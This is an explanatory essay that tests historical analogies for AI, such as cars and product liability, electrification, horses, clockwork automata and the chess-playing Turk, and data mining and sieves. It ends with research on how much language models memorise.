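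The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December" in May. Earlier products stay under the old law unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new one (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

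MacPherson's case was manageable partly because the wheel was already defective when Buick sold the car, it hurt one person in one place, and someone could find the bad wood in the fragments. The car also had a driver, who was using it as its makers intended. Anyone who argues from car law to AI assumes that these conditions hold for AI too.

The analogy to the wheel breaks down when a learned system changes after sale. Its developer can retrain it or rewrite its system prompt while the user sees the same app. EU lawmakers have adjusted the rule by tying liability to control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates may be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider any ability of the product to keep learning after sale.

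AI can cause harm as local as a crash, and the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It does not cover an unfair loan refusal or a gradual decline in how well students write. Cars had effects of this kind too. Nobody could have sued over exhaust fumes or suburban sprawl in Cardozo's court as they could over a broken wheel, and governments that dealt with those problems used other laws. The car is therefore a fair guide here, as long as people remember that product liability addressed only some of the harm cars caused.

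A defect is harder to find in an AI model with billions of weights than in a wheel with a broken spoke. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that there was one and leave the company to rebut it. But a company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could be very useful to a company whose model nobody can fully inspect, though it would have been little use to Buick, since a reasonable inspection could have found the bad wood.

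People also compare AI to a car with a driver when they argue about whether to "put the brakes on" it. A brake lets one person stop one car. A company has something similar if it can pause work on its own model, but slowing a whole industry means getting competitors and governments to accept a common limit and then enforcing it, which is more like the 14 mph rule than a brake. The metaphor wrongly suggests that a control for the whole industry already exists and someone only has to use it.

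### How long a technology takes to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a well-known case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society slowly. The title can mislead, because they count electricity and the internet as normal. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Others have compared it to both electricity and the car, including the publisher O'Reilly and the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

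Electrification illustrates why use can lag far behind invention. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. An electric motor turning the old shafts was a kind of horseless carriage, so the problem Koomen sees in Gmail may be one reason to expect AI to spread slowly.

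Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: developers improve what models can do, companies turn models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives society many chances to shape the outcome. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

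Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the gap between having access to AI and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute that to curious early adopters, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million.

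None of these figures is later than 2025, so they can't settle how fast AI is spreading now, and one had already changed when the guide appeared. Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI gave GPT-5 a switch that picks a model automatically, so users no longer had to learn how to choose one. A software update can very quickly remove a barrier like a menu that people never open, but it can't reorganise a hospital or amend a law. The case for slow diffusion is therefore much stronger for changes that institutions have to make than for changes in what individuals do with an app.

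Innovation Origins describes cars replacing horses on city streets in just over a decade in the early 20th century, but the change took closer to three decades counting from Benz's patent. Cars had to be built in factories, and drivers needed fuel and usable roads, while a new AI model reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, since people still have to change how they work.

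oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if AI's effects do arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is correct, though Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They recommend treating AI as people treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they call their view a prescription as much as a prediction.

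The disagreement matters most if AI improves a great deal. Electrification was slow because people had to do the reorganising. AI adoption will be slow for the same reason as long as people do that work again, but past speeds would be a much weaker guide if AI systems took it over. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits lie outside the technology, so better design can't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

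Slow diffusion wouldn't make it safe to put off all regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name cars among the technologies whose effects on society nobody could predict from the technology alone.

### People as the horses

In most comparisons with the car, people are the drivers, passengers or pedestrians, but in a gloomier version they are the horses. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in production, just as horses had lost theirs to tractors. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

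*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison for AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that relied on their brains. If machines replace brain power as well, it isn't clear what people would turn to next.

Jobs that grow alongside machines may still be lost to them later, as happened with horses. Railways increased the demand for horses in the 19th century, because someone had to cart goods to and from the station, and horses lost that work only when lorries could do it. This history weakens the case of critics who reject the horse comparison, who can point to jobs that have survived AI, such as radiology. The magazine Prospect recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that "People should stop training radiologists now". Nine years later the Mayo Clinic,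 a large American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when he said it. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast.

A better reply is that people, unlike horses, can use the machines that compete with them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability comes more from mastering tools than from biology, so advances in AI often make people more capable too. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who discussed the horse comparison in 2015, pointed out that people can also own capital and vote.

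Owners kept horses to pull things and bred fewer of them once engines did this more cheaply. Employers can lose their reason to hire people in the same way, so the comparison raises a fair question about jobs and wages. It gives no reason to expect the human population to fall, because employers don't decide how many people are born. It also doesn't apply to everyone equally. Someone who owns shares in companies that use AI could gain, while someone who lives entirely on wages would have to rely on new work or on what voters persuade governments to do.

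## Mechanical automata

An automaton is a self-moving machine, especially a clockwork figure that imitates a living thing. Eighteenth-century clockmakers and engineers built automata to imitate living things rather than to do their work. People who compare AI with these figures draw two opposite lessons. Some say a machine only plays out what its maker put into it, as a clockwork boy writes the words someone has set for it. Others say a machine that seems to think must have a person hidden inside, as the most famous chess-playing automaton did.

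### How the figures worked

Jacques Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical flute player in Paris in February 1738. The historian Jessica Riskin (2024) explains in *You Are My Friend* that the figure blew air into a real flute. Earlier musical figures had only moved while a music box made the sound, and the first spectators suspected the same trick. Weights drove two sets of gears. The lower set worked three sets of bellows, which supplied air at three different pressures. The upper set turned a cylinder with cams, shaped pieces that push a lever as they pass, and the levers moved the fingers, lips, tongue and windpipe. The cylinder held the movements for twelve tunes, and visitors could reportedly bring their own flutes for the figure to play.

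Vaucanson modelled his automata's movements on those of human players. To mark the bars of a tune, he had a flautist play it while someone else beat time on the turning cylinder with a sharp stylus. When he built his next automaton, a shepherd with a three-holed pipe, he assumed that each note needed one finger position and one blowing pressure. He found that the pressure also depended on the note before, so that a D needed more air after an E than after a C. Human pipers made this adjustment without being aware of it. Vaucanson had to give his machine twice as many pressures as notes.

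The following winter he showed the piper together with a duck, which flapped its wings, swallowed grain and seemed to excrete it in a changed form. The digestion was fake. Riskin (2016), in *Frolicsome Engines*, writes that the grain stayed hidden near the front and that the rear end was loaded in advance. According to APS News' *February 11, 1738* (2018), it was loaded with breadcrumbs dyed green. Visitors to Vaucanson's show couldn't have told by watching that the flute player really played its instrument while the duck only seemed to digest.

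In the 1770s the Jaquet-Droz family, Swiss clockmakers, built an automaton of a small boy that writes with a quill. It can write any message of up to forty characters, and still does so in a museum in Neuchâtel. The mechanism stores the shapes of the letters separately from the message. A tall column holds three cams for each letter, one to move the pen from side to side, one to move it up and down the page, and one to press it onto the paper or lift it off. A disc with forty adjustable pieces holds the message. Each piece sets the height of the column, which determines which letter's cams the levers follow. An operator can therefore change the message by changing the pieces on the disc, without altering the cams.

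Wolfgang von Kempelen built the chess player known as the Turk in 1769 for the Empress Maria Theresa. It was a figure in Turkish dress, seated at a large box with a chessboard on top. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the doors of the box one after another and held a candle behind the machinery, which seemed to leave no room for a person.

*April 1836 (Notes)* (Pollin, 1997) describes how the Turk's box concealed a man. Its drawer looked as deep as the box, but the back telescoped, so when closed it filled only half the space and left room for his legs. The exhibitor opened the doors in a fixed order so that the man could shift out of sight. Magnets in the chessmen moved pointers under the board, which let him follow the game from below. He had his own board, a candle to see it by, and a pantograph, a set of linked rods that passed his hand movements on to the Turk's arm. The exhibitor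 placed more candles on top of the box to mask the smell of the one inside.

### What audiences made of them

Riskin considers it an anachronism to call Vaucanson's cylinder a program, because nobody had the concept until the twentieth century, though she accepts that a continuous line runs from pinned cylinders to the punched cards of automatic looms, and from those to early computers. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, begins the European part of that line in the 11th century, when clockwork started to play church bells from pegs on a cylinder. Eighteenth-century audiences wanted to know whether living bodies were themselves a kind of machinery, as René Descartes had argued in the 1640s, and which kinds of work needed intelligence.

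The flute player's contemporaries disagreed about whether a machine could ever speak. The journalist Pierre Desfontaines admired the flute player and compared its wires and chains to muscles, but he predicted that no machine would ever speak, because nobody could find out everything the tongue and larynx do. The philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie saw the same machine and concluded that a speaking machine could no longer be thought impossible. In 1778 a priest named Mical presented the Paris Academy of Sciences with two mechanical heads that recited praise of Louis XVI in hoarse voices, swallowing some of the letters. La Mettrie was right about speech, but the flute player had given him little reason for his conclusion. Playing a flute and forming words need different movements, and whether one machine could do both was still part of the neutral analogy.

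Most spectators probably didn't think the figures were alive. A Stanford University article on Riskin's research reports that people knew the duck wasn't alive but thought someone might one day make an artificial creature. Riskin also thinks people "no doubt" knew that the Turk was a hoax and enjoyed it because it raised the question of whether a machine could reason. That is plausible, but no one counted how many people believed the Turk was a genuine machine. Edgar Allan Poe claimed in 1836 that men of mechanical genius everywhere believed it was, and Pollin thinks Poe exaggerated this to make his own exposé look cleverer.

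Weber points out that kings who wanted automation in their gardens chose mechanical people and animals over irrigation systems. People still notice a chatbot more than they notice the software that balances an electricity grid, which may be why the automaton comes so readily to mind as a comparison for AI. Chatbots talk, as Mical's heads did. Gentner's work on analogy suggests that a surface likeness of this kind prompts people to think of a comparison without making it a sound one.

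### Lovelace's objection

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine is the usual source for the lesson that a machine contains only what its maker put in. Babbage designed it in the 1830s as a general calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom did, but he never finished building it. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of Babbage's lectures on the engine in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English the next year and added long notes, titled *Notes by the Translator*. In the last note, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

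Spelled out, with one premise that she left unstated, her argument is:

1. The engine does only what the cards order it to do.
2. People can put on the cards only operations that they know how to specify.
3. So the engine does only what people know how to order.
4. To originate something, it would have to do more than that.
5. So the engine originates nothing.

Lovelace thought people could "know how to order" a calculation without knowing the answer in advance. She wrote that it is enough to know the series of operations, and gave the example of about 295 numbers that astronomers used to describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. Several existing calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of these numbers and disagreed on whether 14 of them were positive or negative. She expected the engine to eliminate the errors of calculation, which would have given astronomers results that none of them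 knew.

In other notes, Lovelace also wrote that people might invent formulas arbitrarily and have the Analytical Engine work out results they would never have thought of looking for, though she expected this to be more of an amusement than a help. She thought the engine might even compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes as operations. Her point was that somebody has to know the steps, so anyone who quotes her to show that a machine can't surprise people or produce a new piece of music is claiming more than she did.

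The third line of the argument is true of the writing boy and of the program that trains a learned system. But it is false of the trained system's behaviour, because nobody could have written on cards the steps by which the system recognises a cat. Someone could defend the line by saying that people who order a machine to find a way of recognising cats have also ordered the recognising. But in that sense a parent who pays for violin lessons knows how to order a concerto, and the argument no longer rules out much.

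Lovelace began the same note by warning that people tend to overrate a new subject and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. Weber quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on a modern version of the second error, in which people say that a piece of AI is just a computation once researchers understand it.

### Turing's reply

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he noted that nothing she knew about the engine suggested it could learn, but that this doesn't show that no machine ever could.

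He then considered two versions of her objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new, and he asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from what their teachers taught them. The second was that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked something out too hastily. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to the mistake of assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

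Turing's reply that machines surprise him is weaker than it looks. A man who adds up his shopping wrongly will be surprised by the total at the till, but nobody would say that the till originated it. Turing knew that critics would attribute the surprise to him rather than to the machine, and answered that the same could be said of a surprise from a person or a book. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open what would count as originating something.

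Turing's discussion of learning is much better. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments, instead of programming all of an adult's abilities. He wrote that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, even if the teacher could predict some of its behaviour. Someone who programs an ordinary calculation, by contrast, tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought it looked strange, once machines could learn, to claim that they can only do what people know how to order them to do.

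Turing's 1950 remark about the teacher's ignorance was a forecast, and it describes present training fairly well. It doesn't settle how much of that ignorance research can remove (a question about opacity) or whether a system that produces something new also has goals of its own (a question about agency). But it does mean we can't assume that people knew what they were putting into a system just because they made it.

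### Cams and weights

A small example shows the difference between the writing boy and a learned system. Suppose a machine must give 3 for an input of 1, and 5 for an input of 2. A clockmaker can cut a cam with a bump of height 3 at the first position and one of height 5 at the second. A learned system can use the formula y = w·x + b, which has two weights, and training on the two examples will bring w close to 2 and b close to 1. Both machines give the right answers. The table shows what happens when someone files down the cam's second bump or lowers w.

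| Machine | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Output for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam as cut | 3 | 5 | none |
| Cam with second bump filed down | 3 | 4 | none |
| Weights: w = 2, b = 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weights: w = 1.5, b = 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

Filing down a bump on the cam changes only one output, because the cam stores each movement in its own place. Changing w alters every output, because neither weight stores the 3 or the 5. The cam also produces no movement for an input of 3, where nobody cut a bump, while the formula gives 7 even though nobody entered that value.

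In a large language model, each output depends on many weights, and each weight affects many outputs. Developers can't make the model write a particular sentence by setting one weight, as the boy's operator can make him write a particular letter by changing one piece of the disc. Models do sometimes memorise passages from their training text and repeat them word for word, which looks like clockwork, but the model has no separate part for each passage as the automaton has a cam for each letter.

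Vaucanson had to discover that a D needs more air after an E before he could build that rule into his mechanical piper. If someone trained a system on measurements of pipers' breath, its weights could come to reflect the same rule even if neither the pipers nor the developers had noticed it. People would in a sense have supplied the rule, since it came from their playing, but no one would have put it there knowingly, as Vaucanson did.

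The clockwork lesson does hold in other respects. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, the model is as fixed a mechanism as the cylinder. The same input gives the same probabilities for the next word, apart from small rounding differences, and replies vary mainly because developers usually have the program pick among the likely words at random. The lesson is also a useful caution against reading too much into expressive behaviour. The Jaquet-Droz family built a lady who plays the harpsichord, seems to sigh with emotion, and goes on breathing for an hour after the performance. Her makers designed each breath, whereas a chatbot's "I'm so sorry to hear that" comes from training on large amounts of text in which people comfort each other. Both behaviours can be explained without a feeling, which is a reason for caution but not proof that there is none.

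### Poe and the chess player

Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, where its then owner, Johann Maelzel, was exhibiting it. In an essay published in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, he correctly argued that the Turk must contain a man. Some of his reasons are now more interesting than his conclusion, because people still use versions of them.

Poe began by comparing the Turk with Babbage's calculating machinery. In the essay, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), he writes that a calculation is "fixed and determinate". Each step follows from the one before, so he could imagine gears carrying it out. In chess no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent is free to choose, so Poe inferred that a machine couldn't play. Riskin reports that when she gives this essay to engineering students, they can't see why a machine couldn't respond to each move.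 Poe had assumed that a machine must run through its movements regardless of what happens around it, which was a fair description of the flute player but not of machines in general.

He also argued from the fact that the Turk sometimes lost:

1. If an inventor can make a machine play chess at all, an extension of the same principle will make it win a game, and a further extension will make it win every game.
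2. An inventor who could do this would hardly leave the machine unfinished.
3. So a true machine "would always win".
4. The Turk doesn't always win.
5. So the Turk is not a true machine.

Poe was wrong to assume that a chess machine would always win, because two such machines playing each other couldn't both win. Making legal moves is also far easier than finding the best one, since there are more possible games than a program could ever examine. The Library of America (2018) describes Poe's assumption as overconfidence in the invincibility of logic-based technologies. Today's chess programs beat every human player but still lose to one another. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, played 1,000 games against the program Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest.

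The premise fails more generally for learned systems. A trained system can do very well overall and still get a particular case badly wrong, and its developer has no further extension of the principle ready that would remove the remaining errors. Turing wrote that a process a machine has learned doesn't give completely certain results, and he expected machines that had been taught to show something like human fallibility without anyone arranging it. An error in a chatbot's reply is therefore not evidence that a person wrote it.

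Poe also noticed that the Turk took longer over some moves than others, and argued that a machine would have kept regular time. But a chatbot that takes longer over a long answer, or answers the same question differently on two days, is doing what its programs make it do. People who make Poe's inference today often also reason from his premise in the other direction, and trust an answer because they think a computer can't get things wrong.

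Poe's most famous argument that a man was hidden in the Turk was based on how well it played, but he had better evidence about who was inside. He noted that William Schlumberger, a chess player in Maelzel's company, was never in sight while the Turk was playing, and that the exhibitions had stopped when Schlumberger fell ill. Schlumberger was indeed the operator. Two boys had seen him climb out of the box in Baltimore in 1827, and a newspaper there had printed their story. Jacques-François Mouret, an earlier operator, had told his own story in a Paris magazine in 1834. Poe was wrong about where the operator sat, and in the same essay he repeated, without suspicion, that Vaucanson's duck digested its food.

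### The people behind AI

Hidden people still pass for machines, as the workers behind Khadpe and colleagues' travel-booking "chatbot" did. Companies have a stronger motive than researchers to hide people this way, because investors may pay more for software than for a staffed office.

Builder.ai shows how hard it can be to establish whether people were posing as an AI. The London company, which had Microsoft among its investors, sold made-to-order apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, and it became insolvent in May 2025. Posts on social media then claimed that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India, and many news outlets repeated this. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, spoke to former employees and reported that the story was false. The company did have hundreds of developers, who wrote customers' apps, but according to him it also had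 a team that built real AI tools. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of the work its AI did. Both reports could be correct, because a firm can oversell its software without having people pretend to be the software.

In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a service named after the Turk. Companies use it to pay people small sums for tasks such as saying what is in a photograph, and a program can send out the task and collect the answer as if another program had done it. Researchers used the service to label ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs on which many image-recognition systems later trained. Other workers rate chatbots' replies, and developers use the ratings as rewards. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions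 of violence and sexual abuse, so that a program could learn to detect them.

Critics of AI companies are right that this labour is easy to overlook, and the word "learning" makes it easier still. A system recognises a dog partly because someone on Mechanical Turk once clicked on pictures of dogs. But the comparison with Kempelen's machine is misleading about when people do the work. The Turk couldn't play without Schlumberger choosing every move during the game. A labeller's judgements affect the weights during training, and the finished system can then work without the labeller, even on photographs that no labeller has seen. Workers may still check some of its answers or take over when it fails, and how many do so varies by product.

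Some developers publish their language models' weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can test whether such a model needs a hidden person to answer. They can download the weights, disconnect from the internet and ask the model a question. If it replies, no hidden person is writing the answer. The test does not reveal who labelled the training data or what they were paid.

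## Mining and sifting machinery

A language model can answer a question with the internet disconnected and no hidden person writing for it, so people naturally suppose that the answer was already in the training data and the machine dug it out. The vocabulary reinforces this idea, since programmers "mine" data and "extract" knowledge from it, and executives call data the new oil.

### From an insult to a field

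"Data mining" began as an insult. Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, a computer scientist who helped found the field, has told the term's history twice, with slightly different dates. His reply to a reader in *Who invented the term "Data Mining"?* (Eisenberg and Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2002) traced it to statisticians of the 1960s. *The Journey of Knowledge Discovery* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2012) gave "data fishing" and "data dredging" as the terms of the 1960s and dated "data mining" to around 1990. In both accounts, statisticians used the term to criticise people who searched data for any correlation at all, without a hypothesis, because such a search will probably find something even in random numbers.

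In the late 1980s Rakesh Agrawal and other database researchers began looking for useful patterns in large collections of records and called this "database mining". They switched to "data mining" partly because a company named HNC had trademarked the earlier phrase for a product and sent strongly worded letters to people who used it.

When Piatetsky-Shapiro named a workshop on the subject in 1989, he rejected "data mining" because he found it prosaic, statisticians used it as an insult, and it left out what people were mining for. He chose "Knowledge Discovery in Databases" instead. The workshop drew 69 submissions from 12 countries. Academics took up his term, but businesses and the press preferred "data mining". By early 2002, a Google search for "data mining" returned about 520,000 pages, against 87,300 for "knowledge discovery".

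His complaint about what people are mining for persists in a standard textbook, *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques*. The passage given in O'Reilly's *What Is Data Mining?* calls the term a misnomer. It says that digging gold out of rock is called gold mining, not rock mining, so "knowledge mining from data" would be more accurate. The textbook still describes "mining" as a vivid word for finding a few precious nuggets in a great deal of raw material.

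Data mining and machine learning share many methods but are not the same. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Data Mining* (2006) describes data mining as the art of finding and extracting useful patterns in very large collections of data to guide action directly. A supermarket that uses its data to decide where to put the butter is mining data in this sense. Building a chatbot is a different task, and the image of extracting nuggets may not fit it.

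### Data as oil

In 2011 Peter Sondergaard of the consultancy Gartner said, "Information is the oil of the 21st century, and analytics is the combustion agent." The data scientist Shkunov (2022) quotes this in *Cleaning the oil spill of data metaphors* as typical of a business view that data is a raw material that becomes valuable once processed. People who hold this view tend to conclude that companies should record as much data as possible.

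Raw data is like crude oil in that most people can't do much with either until it is processed. But the conclusion depends on other facts about oil that don't hold for data. Oil formed before anyone drilled for it, barrels of the same grade are interchangeable, and each barrel burns only once. Hospital scans, by contrast, exist only because someone decided to make them, a bank can't use them in place of loan records, and the hospital can use them many times. Shkunov stresses the first difference. An analyst has to choose what to measure, how to measure it and how to record it, but the phrase "data collection" makes it sound as though the results already existed.

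Data, unlike oil, can also be about people. Google launched Street View without blurring faces and number plates, which compromised the privacy of people who had been standing in the street. A company that thinks of its records as a fuel reserve can easily miss this kind of harm.

Shkunov collects several replacements. Garfield Benjamin has suggested replacing "data collection" with "data creation" or "compiling data", which are more accurate. Sara Watson prefers comparisons with the body, such as a footprint or fingerprint. These remind readers that data comes from people, but people leave footprints without meaning to, whereas they wrote much of the text used to train language models so that others would read it. Shkunov also suggests keeping the oil metaphor and taking its unflattering side seriously, since processing data harms the environment too.

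### What a sieve does

The oil metaphor is mainly about value. Anyone who uses mining to explain how a learned system works needs a more exact comparison, and the simplest machine that fits is a sieve or a gold pan. It works like this:

1. The valuable items are in the material before the machine runs.
2. The machine separates them from the rest.
3. It doesn't change them.
4. So whatever comes out was already in the material, and if the material held nothing valuable, the tray stays empty.

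Even some mining doesn't work this way. Gold often occurs as metal, but iron ore contains no lumps of iron, so a furnace has to make the metal through a chemical reaction.

A lot of software does work like a sieve. Searching an email account for "invoice" returns every message containing the word, unaltered, or a notice that there are none. A spam filter's training data determines which messages it catches, but the filter moves them into a folder without rewriting them.

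Agrawal's early patterns, called association rules, also fit fairly well. Suppose a shop has records of five baskets:

- bread and butter
- bread, butter and milk
- bread and butter
- bread and milk
- milk

Three of the five baskets contain both bread and butter, so the pair has a *support* of 60%. Three of the four baskets with bread also contain butter, so the rule "bread, therefore butter" has a *confidence* of 75%. A program counts such combinations and lists the ones that pass thresholds set by a person. Anyone could check the result by hand. If the shop asks only for pairs with a support of at least 70%, the program returns an empty list, as a sieve would leave an empty tray.

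The comparison becomes less accurate when the shop uses the result. A manager who moves the butter next to the bread expects next week's customers to behave like last week's, and that forecast wasn't in the records that supplied the 75% count.

### Asking about something nobody recorded

A learned system makes this kind of leap every time it handles a new input. Suppose a driver has kept three receipts from a car park, showing £2 for one hour, £4 for two hours and £8 for four. One program searches the receipts. Another fits a straight line to them, y = w·x + b, where x is the number of hours and y is the price in pounds, and training sets w to 2 and b to 0. The driver doesn't know that the car park caps its charge at £8 a day.

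| Hours | Search of the receipts | Fitted line | Actual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £2 | £2 |
| 3 | nothing | £6 | £6 |
| 4 | £8 | £8 | £8 |
| 10 | nothing | £20 | £8 |

The search is never wrong, but it can't give a price for three hours because nobody had recorded one. The line doubles the number of hours, which gives the right answer for three hours (£6) and a wrong one for ten (£20). Nothing in the output shows that the second answer is less reliable than the first. Better arithmetic wouldn't help, because a flat rate of £2 an hour and a capped rate fit the three receipts equally well. To find out which rate applies, the driver would need to see another receipt or check the sign.

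It would be easy to make this program refuse any question about more than four hours. Making a language model refuse questions beyond its training text is much harder, because no equally simple rule identifies them. The model can always generate likely next words, so by default it always produces some reply. Even "I don't know" is a reply that the model has to generate, and developers have to train it to do so at the right times.

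Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a sieve will expect it to return nothing when there is nothing to find. In 2023 a New York lawyer working on *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT for precedents and prepared a brief that cited court decisions that didn't exist. He told the judge that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine, and the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. A search engine that found no useful precedent wouldn't have written one. His mistake may be common, since "search engine" was among the most popular comparisons in Cheng and colleagues' survey of Americans.

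The model generates an invented court case by the same procedure as an apt new sentence, so engineers cannot remove fabrication as a separate fault and leave the useful answers alone. Developers can still make fabrications rarer, and many chatbots now search the web before they reply. The search does work like a sieve, because it finds documents and returns them unchanged, but the model still writes the summary and can get it wrong.

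Defenders of the sieve analogy can repair it. Daniel Miessler, who writes a technology newsletter, imagines a coin sorter the size of the sun, with billions of slots in many layers. Falling coins change the shapes of the slots. He then replaces the coins with light from Earth that carries everything people know. He concludes that the output isn't foreign to us, because it is "just a view of what we sent it".

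This is much better than an ordinary sieve because it includes training. The receipts did shape the line, and the output depends on both the question and that shape. But none of the receipts showed £20. Miessler could correctly reply that the receipts and the choice of a straight line together determined that answer, but "what we sent it" would then have to include errors that nobody sent. Anyone who took the phrase literally would trust the £20 too much.

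### Fool's gold

Smith (2020), in *Data mining fool's gold*, makes a modern version of the statisticians' old complaint. He argues that large data sets inevitably contain a huge number of patterns and that algorithms have no effective way to tell the useful ones from coincidences. He adds that as data has accumulated, the number of possible patterns has grown exponentially relative to the number of useful ones, so any pattern that data mining finds is increasingly likely to be worthless.

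Suppose a company records 1,000 unrelated facts about each customer. These facts form 499,500 pairs. A common statistical test reports a link when chance alone would produce one that strong only 5% of the time, so it will report about 25,000 false links. Doubling the number of unrelated facts to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of false links, to about 100,000. Patterns can also combine more than two facts, and just 20 facts can be combined in over a million ways.

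A prospector can test a yellow lump with acid. The closest equivalent for a data miner is to test the pattern on records that weren't used to find it. Of the 25,000 false links, about 1,250 would pass a second test by chance, and about 60 would pass a third. Smith's claim that algorithms have no effective way to sort patterns therefore seems too strong where fresh data is plentiful, but it is much more convincing for the stock market, which has only one history to search. Fresh data also has to cover the cases people care about. In the car park example, a hundred more receipts for short stays would all have confirmed the line.

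Smith's argument also counts against the sieve analogy. Coincidences and useful patterns are both present in the data, and they look the same there. A useful pattern is valuable because it will hold for the next customer, which is a fact about customers rather than about the records.

Language models do fairly well on this test. They predict text that wasn't in their training data far better than chance, so the patterns they have picked up can't be mostly coincidences. But that result is an average over many predictions, so it isn't a reason to trust a particular citation.

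### What a model stores

A model sometimes returns its training text word for word, and in those cases the sieve analogy is nearly right. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) had to separate memorisation from generalisation before they could measure how much a model can store. Their example is a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the answer may have stored that line, or it may have learned to multiply.

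They define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that someone who has the model can write the text down in fewer bits, beyond what general knowledge of such texts would save:

memorised bits = (bits needed using general knowledge alone) − (bits needed using the trained model as well)

To rule out generalisation, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so encoding a symbol takes at least 11 bits without memorisation. If a trained model gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half, encoding that symbol takes only 1 bit, and the model has memorised the other 10. They added up the memorised bits over whole data sets of increasing size. The total rose at first and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per weight.

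At that rate, a model with a billion weights could store about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, which is enough for roughly 900 novels as plain text and more if compressed. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so most of that space isn't available for storing examples. Doubling the size to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The figure varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test on another family of small models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per weight, or 100 megabytes for a billion weights. Both figures measure what the models stored after training, so the models might have been able to hold more. Still, either figure is low enough to refute the idea that a large model contains all its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion fragments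 of text. If 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model has room for about one five-hundredth of a bit per fragment.

With ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until their capacity was nearly full, and then memorisation fell and generalisation improved. One theory is that a model without room to store examples separately has to use the same weights for what they have in common. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the text. When trained on the largest data sets, their models reproduced passages from the training text no more often than similar passages that weren't in it, so even a word-for-word match didn't show that a model had stored the passage.

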